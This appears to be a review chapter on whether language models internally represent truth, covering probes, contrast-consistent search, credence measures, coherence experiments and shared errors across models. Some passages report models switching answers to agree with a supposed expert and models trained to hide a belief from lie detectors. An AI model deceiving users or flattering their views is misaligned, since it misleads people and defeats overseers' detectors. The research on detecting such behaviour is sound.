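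Ravfogel and colleagues also examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, another open model, from different stages of its training. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of facts the model completed correctly rose from 24% to 88%. Over the same period, a classifier that used the model's internal state to separate true from false contexts improved from 0.59 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two abilities developed together and more gradually than in the small models, and normalisation did not seem to produce the separation. The one-layer network therefore shows one way a true/false distinction can arise, but larger models may use others.

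Models also learn consistent falsehoods outside these small experiments. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false content and compared them with models trained on matching truthful content. At a training dose of 1,000, the models trained on false content gave the false answer to direct questions 95.8% to 100% of the time. In Guess the Capital, a card game in which a fixed procedure turned the models' factual answers into choices, false training increased the choice of the false answer by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. A falsehood that a model repeats almost every time it is asked directly can thus have much less influence on a related decision.

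Most mistakes in real text are neither random nor part of a complete false system. Ravfogel and colleagues note that their corpora lack the logical links of ordinary language, such as the fact that a person cannot be both alive and dead. Writers who think Sydney is Australia's capital agree with one another, but their claim conflicts with what they may say about the location of Parliament House. The toy corpora may therefore make a popular mistake look harder to detect than it would be in ordinary text. Of the experiments described here, Krestnikov's trial with added verification steps comes closest to measuring the effect of such conflicts, but its only measure was pair accuracy.

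## Studies of how models represent truth internally

Ravfogel and colleagues could calculate the truth direction of their one-layer network from its weights because the network was small. Nobody can yet do this for a model with billions of weights. Researchers instead record the activity inside a large model while it processes statements, then train a much simpler program to predict from each recording whether the statement is true. If the predictions are accurate, the model's internal state contains information about truth.

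Most such programs learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. A more ambitious approach is to look, without labels, for an internal signal that behaves as consistently as truth does. This is the most direct test of whether consistency can identify truth inside a model.

### Linear probes and truth directions

A transformer processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers usually study the activations at the last token, which can contain information about the whole statement. A probe is a classifier that receives only these activations, not the text.

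Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a typical method. They run labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" through a model, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the average from each list. A linear probe then gives a statement the probability

σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the statement's centred activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. Training adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels, and the resulting w is the truth direction at that layer. With only two activations and w = (2, −1), for example, a statement with activations (1.2, −0.6) would score 2.4 + 0.6 = 3, for a probability of 0.95, and one with activations (−1, 1) would score −3, for a probability of 0.05.

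A probe can score well by learning something that merely correlates with truth in its training statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this on LLaMA 30b, an open model from Meta. Like Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell before them, they used small neural networks as probes. When they trained the probes on some topics and tested them on another, accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%. They then negated the test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training set raised it only to 53–60%.

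Accuracy below 50% suggests that the probes had partly learned whether the things a statement mentions belong together. For example, "the earth" and "orbit the sun" belong together even in the false statement "The earth does not orbit the sun." Few of the original statements contained negations, so belonging together nearly coincided with truth.

Researchers can add negations to a probe's training set, but they have more trouble separating truth from other properties because they can label only statements whose truth is settled. On settled questions, the truth is usually also what most people believe, what scientists accept and what appears in textbooks. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe detecting any of these properties instead of truth could pass the usual tests.

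### Information the model may not use

Even an accurate probe might find information that the model does not use to produce its answers. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man can forecast prices accurately by reversing his uncle's predictions, but his forecasts are not what his uncle believes. A probe can likewise combine a model's activations in a way that the model never does.

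*Represented but misread* (2026) found a gap of this kind in two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. Before post-training, both answered "False" to almost every negated statement about cities and countries. Yet probes of the models' activations separated the true negated statements from the false ones almost perfectly. The answers did not reflect this distinction until the developers had trained the models on example answers.

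Researchers test whether a model uses a signal by changing the signal and observing the output. They might push the activations for "Paris is in France" towards the false end of a truth direction, then check whether the model becomes less likely to answer "True". Ravfogel and colleagues made this kind of intervention when they shifted the activations of Llama-3-8B.

### Contrast-consistent search

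Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, made the first attempt to find truth from consistency alone. They wanted a method that would still work where human labels are wrong or unavailable. Their starting point was that truth has consistency properties that, in their view, few other features inside a model are likely to share. The method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

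1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
3. Use a linear probe to give the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true.
4. Adjust the probe to minimise the average, over all questions, of

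(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Neither term in the formula uses labels. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add to 1, so on its own it would allow a probe that always outputs 0.5. The second term is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero, so it penalizes that probe and favors confident answers. The total loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.0925 for the incoherent pair 0.75 and 0.30, and zero for 1 and 0.

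A probe trained with this loss can at best identify which of two answers a model favours. It cannot recover the model's degrees of belief, because the loss is lower for confident outputs however uncertain the model is. For example, outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A direction learned from one dataset usually worked on others, even when the possible answers were "positive" and "negative" instead of "yes" and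 "no".

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by placing wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall, so the model seems to retain knowledge even when its output is false. However, Burns and colleagues found that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the prefix may have harmed the answers simply by being unusual.

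The method does use one piece of outside information. Its loss does not determine which end of the direction is "true", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. As a result, no probe could score below 50%. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could settle the choice without labels.

### Why the loss does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 otherwise. The two probabilities always add to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero even though the probe's answers depend only on whether the number of letters is even.

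A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2. To get the opposite answer, we replace each probability p with 1 − p, which gives 0.1 and 0.8. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1, and a slightly corrected version of the loss is the same for both. We can do this for any selection of questions, so for every possible set of answers, some probe gives those answers with the same loss as the original.

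Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar point about opinion. The probabilities of a claim and its negation always add to 1, including for claims such as "most people believe that Sydney is Australia's capital". A probe for popular opinion could therefore assign 1 to "Sydney is Australia's capital" and 0 to its negation, with zero loss. Russell's objection to the coherence theory of truth applies here almost unchanged, with rival directions in the same activations replacing rival systems of belief.

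The consistency requirement excludes some features. For example, a feature that tracks whether Canberra and Australia belong together has the same value for a statement and its negation. If that value is 0.9, the loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. But any feature that flips when the answer flips will satisfy the requirement.

The theorems show only that misleading probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes might not be linear, or that training might never find them. If truth were the only prominent feature that flipped, the method could still work in practice.

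### What the search finds in practice

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews. They then searched the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, for a direction that separated positive from negative reviews. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the contrast-consistent probes instead identified the added word perfectly. Whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting values.

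In the next experiment, each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and included her opinion, chosen at random, that the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but failed to classify the review. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes might have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt.

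A third experiment avoids that problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to identify the topic of a text. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies and were accurate on other topics. Those probes had learned the consistent view of a character in the prompt.

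Probes can also fail without prompts that might distract them. Levinstein and Herrmann used only plain statements and their negations, with LLaMA 30b. Their probes reached losses between 0.003 and 0.013 but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At two of the three layers they tested, the average output was at least 0.97 for statements without a negation and at most 0.04 for statements with one. The probes had learned to detect negation, which the averaging in the second step was meant to prevent.

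Consistency may have contributed little to the original results. Burns and colleagues also tried a method that finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, without using consistency. It was 70.1% accurate, compared with 71.2% for contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods tend to give the same answers. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but that the next most prominent difference may not reflect knowledge. The original results are therefore better evidence that correct answers are a prominent feature in some models and tasks than that consistency can identify them.

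More constraints would exclude more features. Internal coherence maximization, a later training method, looks for a set of labels that support one another. Farquhar and colleagues expect extra constraints to remove distractions like "Banana" but not the opinions of characters or groups, because a person's opinions can be as consistent as the truth. They add that representing many such opinions helps a model trained on internet text predict what people write.

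### Four criteria for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when it is useful to call an internal signal a belief. They treat consistency as one of four requirements, each of which a signal can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They do not address what gives such a signal its meaning.

Coherence, as they define it, requires more than contrast-consistent search does. The signal must also work for statements joined by "and" or "or", and it must classify "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent signal should not classify both "The number is even" and "The number is odd" as false.

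To count as accurate, the signal must match the facts for most statements that the model should have learned. This requirement excludes probes that detect "Banana", letter counts or the word "not". Herrmann and Levinstein require beliefs to be true, not merely reasonable, because they want beliefs to explain why models perform so well. But accuracy can be tested only on settled questions, and such tests do little to distinguish truth from accepted opinion.

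The third criterion, uniformity, requires that the same method of reading the signal work across subjects. If a direction works for cities, numbers and plants, researchers have some reason to trust it on a subject where nobody knows the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as a practical requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but then researchers would not know where to look for its beliefs about a new one.

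Finally, the model must use the signal as a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it uses the signal this way. Such tests are harder to interpret when nobody knows what the model is doing overall, because accurate beliefs would help a deceptive system as much as an honest one.

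These requirements exclude most of the features that probes picked up instead of truth, but popular opinion could come close to meeting all four. It is usually right on settled questions, covers every subject and is useful for predicting text. It is not perfectly coherent, because majority views can conflict, as they did among the three authors who ranked a, b and c. The best way to distinguish popular opinion from truth is to test statements that most people get wrong.

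### Negation and transfer between topics

Recent studies suggest that the failure on negation depends on the model and the layer. Poulis and colleagues measured how often a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but scored close to 0 on negated ones between layers 4 and 10. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe did well on both kinds of statement.

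*Represented but misread* found that, in the two models without post-training, a probe trained on simple statements registered whether the city and country belonged together but ignored the negation. The study measures the gap between the probe's scores for true and false negated statements, which is negative when the false ones score higher. Training the models on example answers raised this gap from −1.28 to 0.69 in OLMo 2 and from −1.43 to 3.05 in Apertus. LLaMA 30b also had no post-training, which may partly explain Levinstein and Herrmann's poor results.

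*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had already proposed that success on negation depends more on the model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found that probes transferred well across simple logical changes and less well to harder question sets. It counted any score above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard.

Models also represent negation separately from the statement it applies to. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) derived a negation direction from English sentences and used it to add or remove negation in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. Both changes succeeded at least 85% of the time in three models. Together with the probe results, this suggests that the difficulty is in combining the fact with the "not".

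Probes could still transfer well because of wording, if true statements used different words from false ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this by training classifiers on the wording alone. In one experiment, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained probes on statements about cities and tested them on negated statements about Spanish words. Their probes were right 96% and 99% of the time in two sizes of Llama 2, while the wording classifier was right 50% of the time. But when the probes were trained on statements that one number was larger than another and tested on statements that one was smaller, they were right only 7% and 55% of the time.

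Poulis and colleagues also found that transfer weakens when checking a statement takes several steps. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on this task scored 0.82 on it, but one trained on a two-city version scored only 0.57. The longer statements may partly explain the drop. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, turned the truth direction for simple facts by almost 90 degrees.

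### Truth, opinion and expectation

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using statements from five domains: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one domain worked well on the others. This is good evidence that the probes detect the same signal across domains, but that signal may not be truth. The fictional statements include "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which describes a novel and not the world. If a probe classifies both this and "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" as true, it may be detecting what the relevant texts accept.

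The same probes failed when a model's answer depended on a user's opinion. Ying and colleagues recorded a model's answers to science questions, then asked again after a supposed expert had stated a view. They counted it as a lie when the model abandoned its first answer to agree with the expert. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored about 0.55 at detecting these lies, and did somewhat better in models without post-training, reaching 0.74 in one case. The label depends on the model's first answer, which might have been wrong, so the experiment tests honesty more than truth.

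In another test, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted true statements as lies because those statements broke the instruction. A probe that tracked literal truth should have scored near 0, and one that tracked compliance with the instruction should have scored near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a single direction can separate true from false in all these cases, but this doesn't show that models use that direction. On 1,024 factual questions, pushing an eight-billion-parameter model's activations along directions specific to one subject raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average. Pushing along the general direction lowered those odds by about 7%. Both effects are small, but they suggest that the model may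 make the least use of the direction that works most uniformly across datasets.

Common misconceptions test more directly whether a method finds truth or popular opinion. Farquhar and colleagues applied contrast-consistent search and two similar methods to the misconception questions in TruthfulQA. Accuracy on Chinchilla was poor with an ordinary prompt but improved when the researchers prompted the model to read the questions literally and avoid common myths. The activations therefore contained some information that separated truth from misconception, but the researchers had to ask for it in the prompt, and consistency was not a basis for choosing one prompt over the other.

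*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested whether detectors can find beliefs that a model's answers contradict. Thirteen models had learned to hide a belief, which Cooney verified from their written reasoning. Detectors that worked on ordinary prompted lies, including two kinds of activation probe, did much worse on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning was still fairly accurate, scoring 0.82 where 0.5 is chance, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning.

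### Falsehood and impossibility

A model could also represent whether a statement is possible. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false but possible, whereas nothing can be entirely red and not red at the same time. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) studied a related distinction among probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, and reports that models' internal representations reflect human judgements of plausibility.

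Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, examined how a single model, Gemma 3 4B, handles contradictions and paradoxes. The study used a small set of 85 prompts based on 17 philosophical cases. Each case had a problematic statement, three rewordings and a coherent counterpart, such as one describing an object that is red on one side and not on the other. Lee asked the model to label each statement coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (raising a question without contradicting itself). The model chose the expected label 55.3% of the time. It called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including half of the direct contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements.

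The activations separated the statements better than these answers suggest. A linear probe distinguished coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (the average of its accuracy on the two groups), even on cases it was not trained on. Classifiers that used only length or wording scored at most 0.54. This is some evidence that the model represents whether a statement is coherent. However, every coherent statement was also a specially written counterpart, so the probe may have detected some other feature of those sentences. Lee did not intervene on the activations, so the experiment does not show that the model uses this information.

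Lee's four labels also don't cover ordinary falsehoods, so a model that treated the Sydney sentence exactly like a contradiction could have produced the same results. To separate falsehood from impossibility, a study would need to compare true, false but possible, and impossible statements about the same subjects.

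## Measurements of whether a model's answers agree with one another

Most people who use a language model cannot see its activations, but they can compare its answers. Researchers do this systematically by repeating a question, asking other questions whose answers should be consistent with the first, or putting the same question to different models. These comparisons don't require knowing the right answer, but researchers need questions with known answers to measure how well agreement predicts correctness.

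### Reading strength of belief from next-token probabilities

Checking whether a model's degrees of belief, or credences, obey the laws of probability requires a way to assign it credences. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose the Minimal Assent Connection. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is any claim. Its credence in p is then

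cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Here as(p) is the total probability of all replies that amount to "yes", such as "sure" or "indeed", and ds(p) is the total for replies that amount to "no". Suppose a model is asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and gives 0.60 to assent, 0.15 to dissent and 0.25 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 0.8. Counting only the word "yes" would miss other forms of assent and make the figure too low. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of evasive replies.

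This definition does not guarantee that a model's credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat adding up to 1 as a requirement of rationality, which a model can fail to meet. They also limit the definition to the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, because a model that had learned to lie could assent to something it did not believe.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of rationality, including the requirement to be coherent, no more apply to a model with no training beyond pretraining than to a toaster. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of a pretrained model do their job if they help to predict text. Even if some of them represent the world, a false representation would do that job better than a true one if it predicted the text better. On this view, these states are not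 beliefs, and requiring them to be coherent would conflict with their purpose because the text contradicts itself.

Developers can give a model's states the further purpose of being true by rewarding truthful answers, connecting the model to a camera, or training it on text chosen for its truth. Hofweber and colleagues argue that coherence norms apply in those cases, because inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, and for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate whatever the facts are. They concede that human raters may reward answers they believe instead of answers that are true.

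A model that learned from contradictory text and then from rewards for truthfulness has two conflicting purposes. If it contradicts itself, it may have failed to be rational or succeeded in learning its training text. This ambiguity matters much less for judging its answers than for judging the model, because two contradictory answers cannot both be true, whatever the purpose of the states that produced them.

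### Doubts about measured credences

Keeling and Street reject a formula of the same form as the Minimal Assent Connection because it ignores replies such as "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to include these replies by combining, for example, a probability of 70% for "yes" and 12% for "probably" into one credence. Hofweber and colleagues leave them out deliberately. They suggest that "I am quite sure that p" combines assent to p with a comment on the speaker's own state. That is plausible for "quite sure" but less so for "probably", because saying that p is probably true is not assenting to p.

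A second objection is that the probabilities depend on wording. A model can give different probabilities of "yes" to "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", even though the questions mean the same thing. If a formula uses only one wording, the choice of wording is arbitrary.

Counting repeated answers also involves arbitrary choices, such as the temperature, a number users can set to make a model's output more or less predictable. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives "Canberra" 70% and "Sydney" 30% at a temperature of 1, the share for "Canberra" is about 84% at a temperature of 0.5 and 60% at a temperature of 2. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so its credences presumably are too. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature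 of 1, which is typical in training, and allowing every token to be sampled. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the shares should reflect credences.

A number measured from a model can help predict whether an answer is right even if it isn't the model's credence. If two such numbers conflict, the model's judgements may conflict, or the measurement may be unstable. An experiment on coherence has to distinguish between these causes.

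### Seven models and the law of total probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates them by asking the same questions in several wordings. The experiment tests the law of total probability, which says that the probability of an event X is an average over the cases z that it might depend on:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z).

One item is about whether a fictional textile plant will close by the end of the year. Claims of this kind are true 30% of the time. According to the prompt, 65% of news sources are careful and report correctly 85% of the time, while the rest are careless and report correctly 55% of the time. The prompt also describes the sources' past records and lists three current reports, including one from the Vigoum Gazette that the plant will not close.

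Given this information, the probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The probability that the plant will close is 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability is therefore

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. Suppose the model gets the component probabilities right but answers 0.35 when asked directly about the plant. Potash's residual is the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), between that answer and the probability implied by the components, which is about 0.2 here. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a gap of about 2.5 percentage points.

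Seven models each answered 1,590 prompts. For some items, Potash asked every question in three wordings. If a model's residuals on an item are 0.3, 0 and −0.3 across the three wordings, its answers are unstable but show no lasting contradiction. If the residual is 0.3 in all three, the contradiction persists. The table gives the typical size of both effects.

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence |
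|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

On average, the two most coherent models were within 2 percentage points of their own decompositions. GLM and Gemini had the same mean residual, but averaging over several wordings would remove much more of GLM's incoherence than of Gemini's. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items but consistently wrong on a few, which raises its persistent figure because that measure gives more weight to large residuals. The persistent figures are uncertain because they come from only 83 repeated tests. Potash can rule out a persistent figure of zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, but not for the other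 three models.

Simpler checks would have missed most of this incoherence. When asked about every possible case, all seven models gave probabilities that added up to almost exactly 1. Residuals were also close to zero on synthetic items that stated every number and required only a calculation. They were largest when the evidence was verbal and the claim had several linked parts, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. A model's answers were no more coherent on wordings that led it to reason for longer.

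### What incoherence reveals about error

Potash generated the items from known probabilities, so the experiment could also measure accuracy. In every model, larger residuals tended to occur with larger errors in the direct answer. The rank correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.62, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two always rise together.

Part of this relation follows from arithmetic, because the residual can never exceed the error of the direct answer plus the error of the decomposition. A residual of 0.5 therefore guarantees that at least one of the two is wrong by 0.25 or more.

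However, answers that agree with one another may still be wrong. When the residual was 0.1 or less, the models' direct answers still had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds. Some of that error reflects how a model translates words such as "usually" into numbers.

A large residual also doesn't indicate which answer to trust. Among cases with residuals above 0.5, the decomposition was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. In a separate test of causal reasoning, DeepSeek had to estimate the chance that a battery would keep its capacity if technicians charged it slowly, whichever production line it came from. It answered 0.67, the share of slowly charged batteries that had kept their capacity. That figure was too high because most of those batteries came from the older production line, where batteries did better. DeepSeek's answers to the component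 questions were all correct and implied the right figure, 0.605, so the contradiction exposed an error that those answers could have corrected.

### Semantic entropy

Most questions do not come with a set of component probabilities, but anyone can ask them repeatedly. Semantic entropy, a method developed by Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar, uses the spread of the answers to detect errors. It groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates

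−Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. In the earlier *Fight Club* example, where the answers split 40%, 35% and 25% among three directors, the semantic entropy is about 1.08 nats. If every answer names David Fincher, it is zero, whether the model writes "David Fincher" or "It was David Fincher".

Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. Another trained system usually judges whether they do, so the measure of agreement depends on that system's standard of entailment.

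*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The score was the probability that semantic entropy would rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. For errors that varied between samples, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92. We would expect this if wrong guesses scatter, like the three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for the same person in Kalai and colleagues' paper.

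### Errors that a model repeats

Tan and colleagues also studied what they call self-consistent errors. They took each model's most probable answer to a question and drew 15 more at random. They counted a self-consistent error when all 16 answers had the same meaning and were wrong. Semantic entropy scored only 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors.

The definition almost guarantees this failure, because answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of zero. It is more informative that other detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.53 to 0.75 on these errors and 0.67 to 0.85 on other errors. Probes of the model's activations scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on the others, even though they had trained on labelled answers from the same dataset. Self-consistent errors thus look more like correct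 answers than other errors do, both inside the model and in its output.

Tan and colleagues compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama series, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. This resembles what happens as a model approaches perfect prediction of text, when it stops making random guesses but still repeats popular falsehoods. Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause, but suggest that either the training text or later training could be responsible.

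Their sampling temperature of 0.5 may also have contributed, because it makes answers more uniform than a temperature of 1 does. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the right answer 0.1. Fifteen samples would all be wrong about 21% of the time at that temperature, but about 83% of the time at 0.5. An error can therefore become self-consistent merely because the model gives it a higher probability than the right answer.

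*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports many confident errors even at a temperature of 1. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants drew 50 answers per question from three OpenAI models. The questions came from a mathematics competition and from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question. Higher agreement was associated with correct majority answers in every comparison, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

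On the science test, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini repeated its answers less often but was about as accurate. Part of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions, which is unrelated to the question's subject. Both models are old, and newer ones score much higher on such tests. But the result fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that post-training often makes models overconfident, and it shows why the same level of agreement can go with different levels of accuracy in different models.

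### Repeated trials on easy questions

Recent models still repeat some errors on questions that most people can answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models each of 544 questions six times. The questions came in groups of four similar ones. One task was to count the mugs in a picture that had no steam rising from them. People given one attempt at a sample of the questions answered 91% correctly.

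One measure of reliability was the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. If a model gets a question right in five of six trials, the chance that four trials chosen from those six are all correct is only one in three, because only 5 of the 15 possible choices leave out the failure. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts and passed the stricter test for 92.4% of the groups. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2% of single attempts and passed the stricter test for 63.0% of the groups.

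On average, about half of the shortfall on the stricter test came from questions that a model failed in all six trials, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. The balance differed greatly between models:

| Four attempts at one question | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 97.5% | 52.6% |
| Some right and some wrong | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| All wrong | 2.1% | 16.4% |

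Asking again would often reveal that Flash-Lite was unreliable, but when Astra, the more accurate model, got a question wrong, it usually got it wrong every time. The remaining errors of Tan and colleagues' larger models were also mostly persistent. Kelly and colleagues scored only whether answers were correct, so some repeated failures may have involved different wrong answers.

The exam's designers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it does not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. About 73% of the errors were mistakes in reading an image, so most did not come from popular falsehoods. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle after the examiners had changed a crucial condition. Those errors are closer to the sceptic's concern, because the model gave the common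 answer instead of the correct one.

Different models often failed the same question. When at least three models had trouble with a group, the hardest of its four questions accounted for 61% of the failures on average. If each model's failures had fallen on a random question, the figure would have been 43%. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question.

### Errors that different models share

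Asking a second model is useful only if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They also found that adding a probe of a second model's activations to a probe of the first raised scores for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

Other measurements found that models often agree on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option substantially more often than the one third of the time expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and, more worryingly, between more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that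 models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

The figures of 9.6% and 87% are compatible because they measure different things. Tan and colleagues measured how often a second model repeats the first model's error in every sample, and they included cases where the second model was right. The Colombian study included only models that were wrong, and its questions offered a few tempting options instead of leaving the answer open. A second model may therefore correct many errors but still tend to confirm the ones it misses.

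Correlation limits the benefit of adding more models. If every pair of M estimates has errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates with that correlation are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Repeated estimates from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, which makes thirty of them worth only 1.1. Consulting different models is better than repeating one, but either way the gain is far from that of thirty independent witnesses. Errors in the answer key were not the main cause, since removing the suspect items barely changed the shared error.

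Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model in a group is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen cases are too few for a precise estimate. The models did not necessarily give the same wrong answer on those problems, but no method of choosing among their answers could have found the right one.

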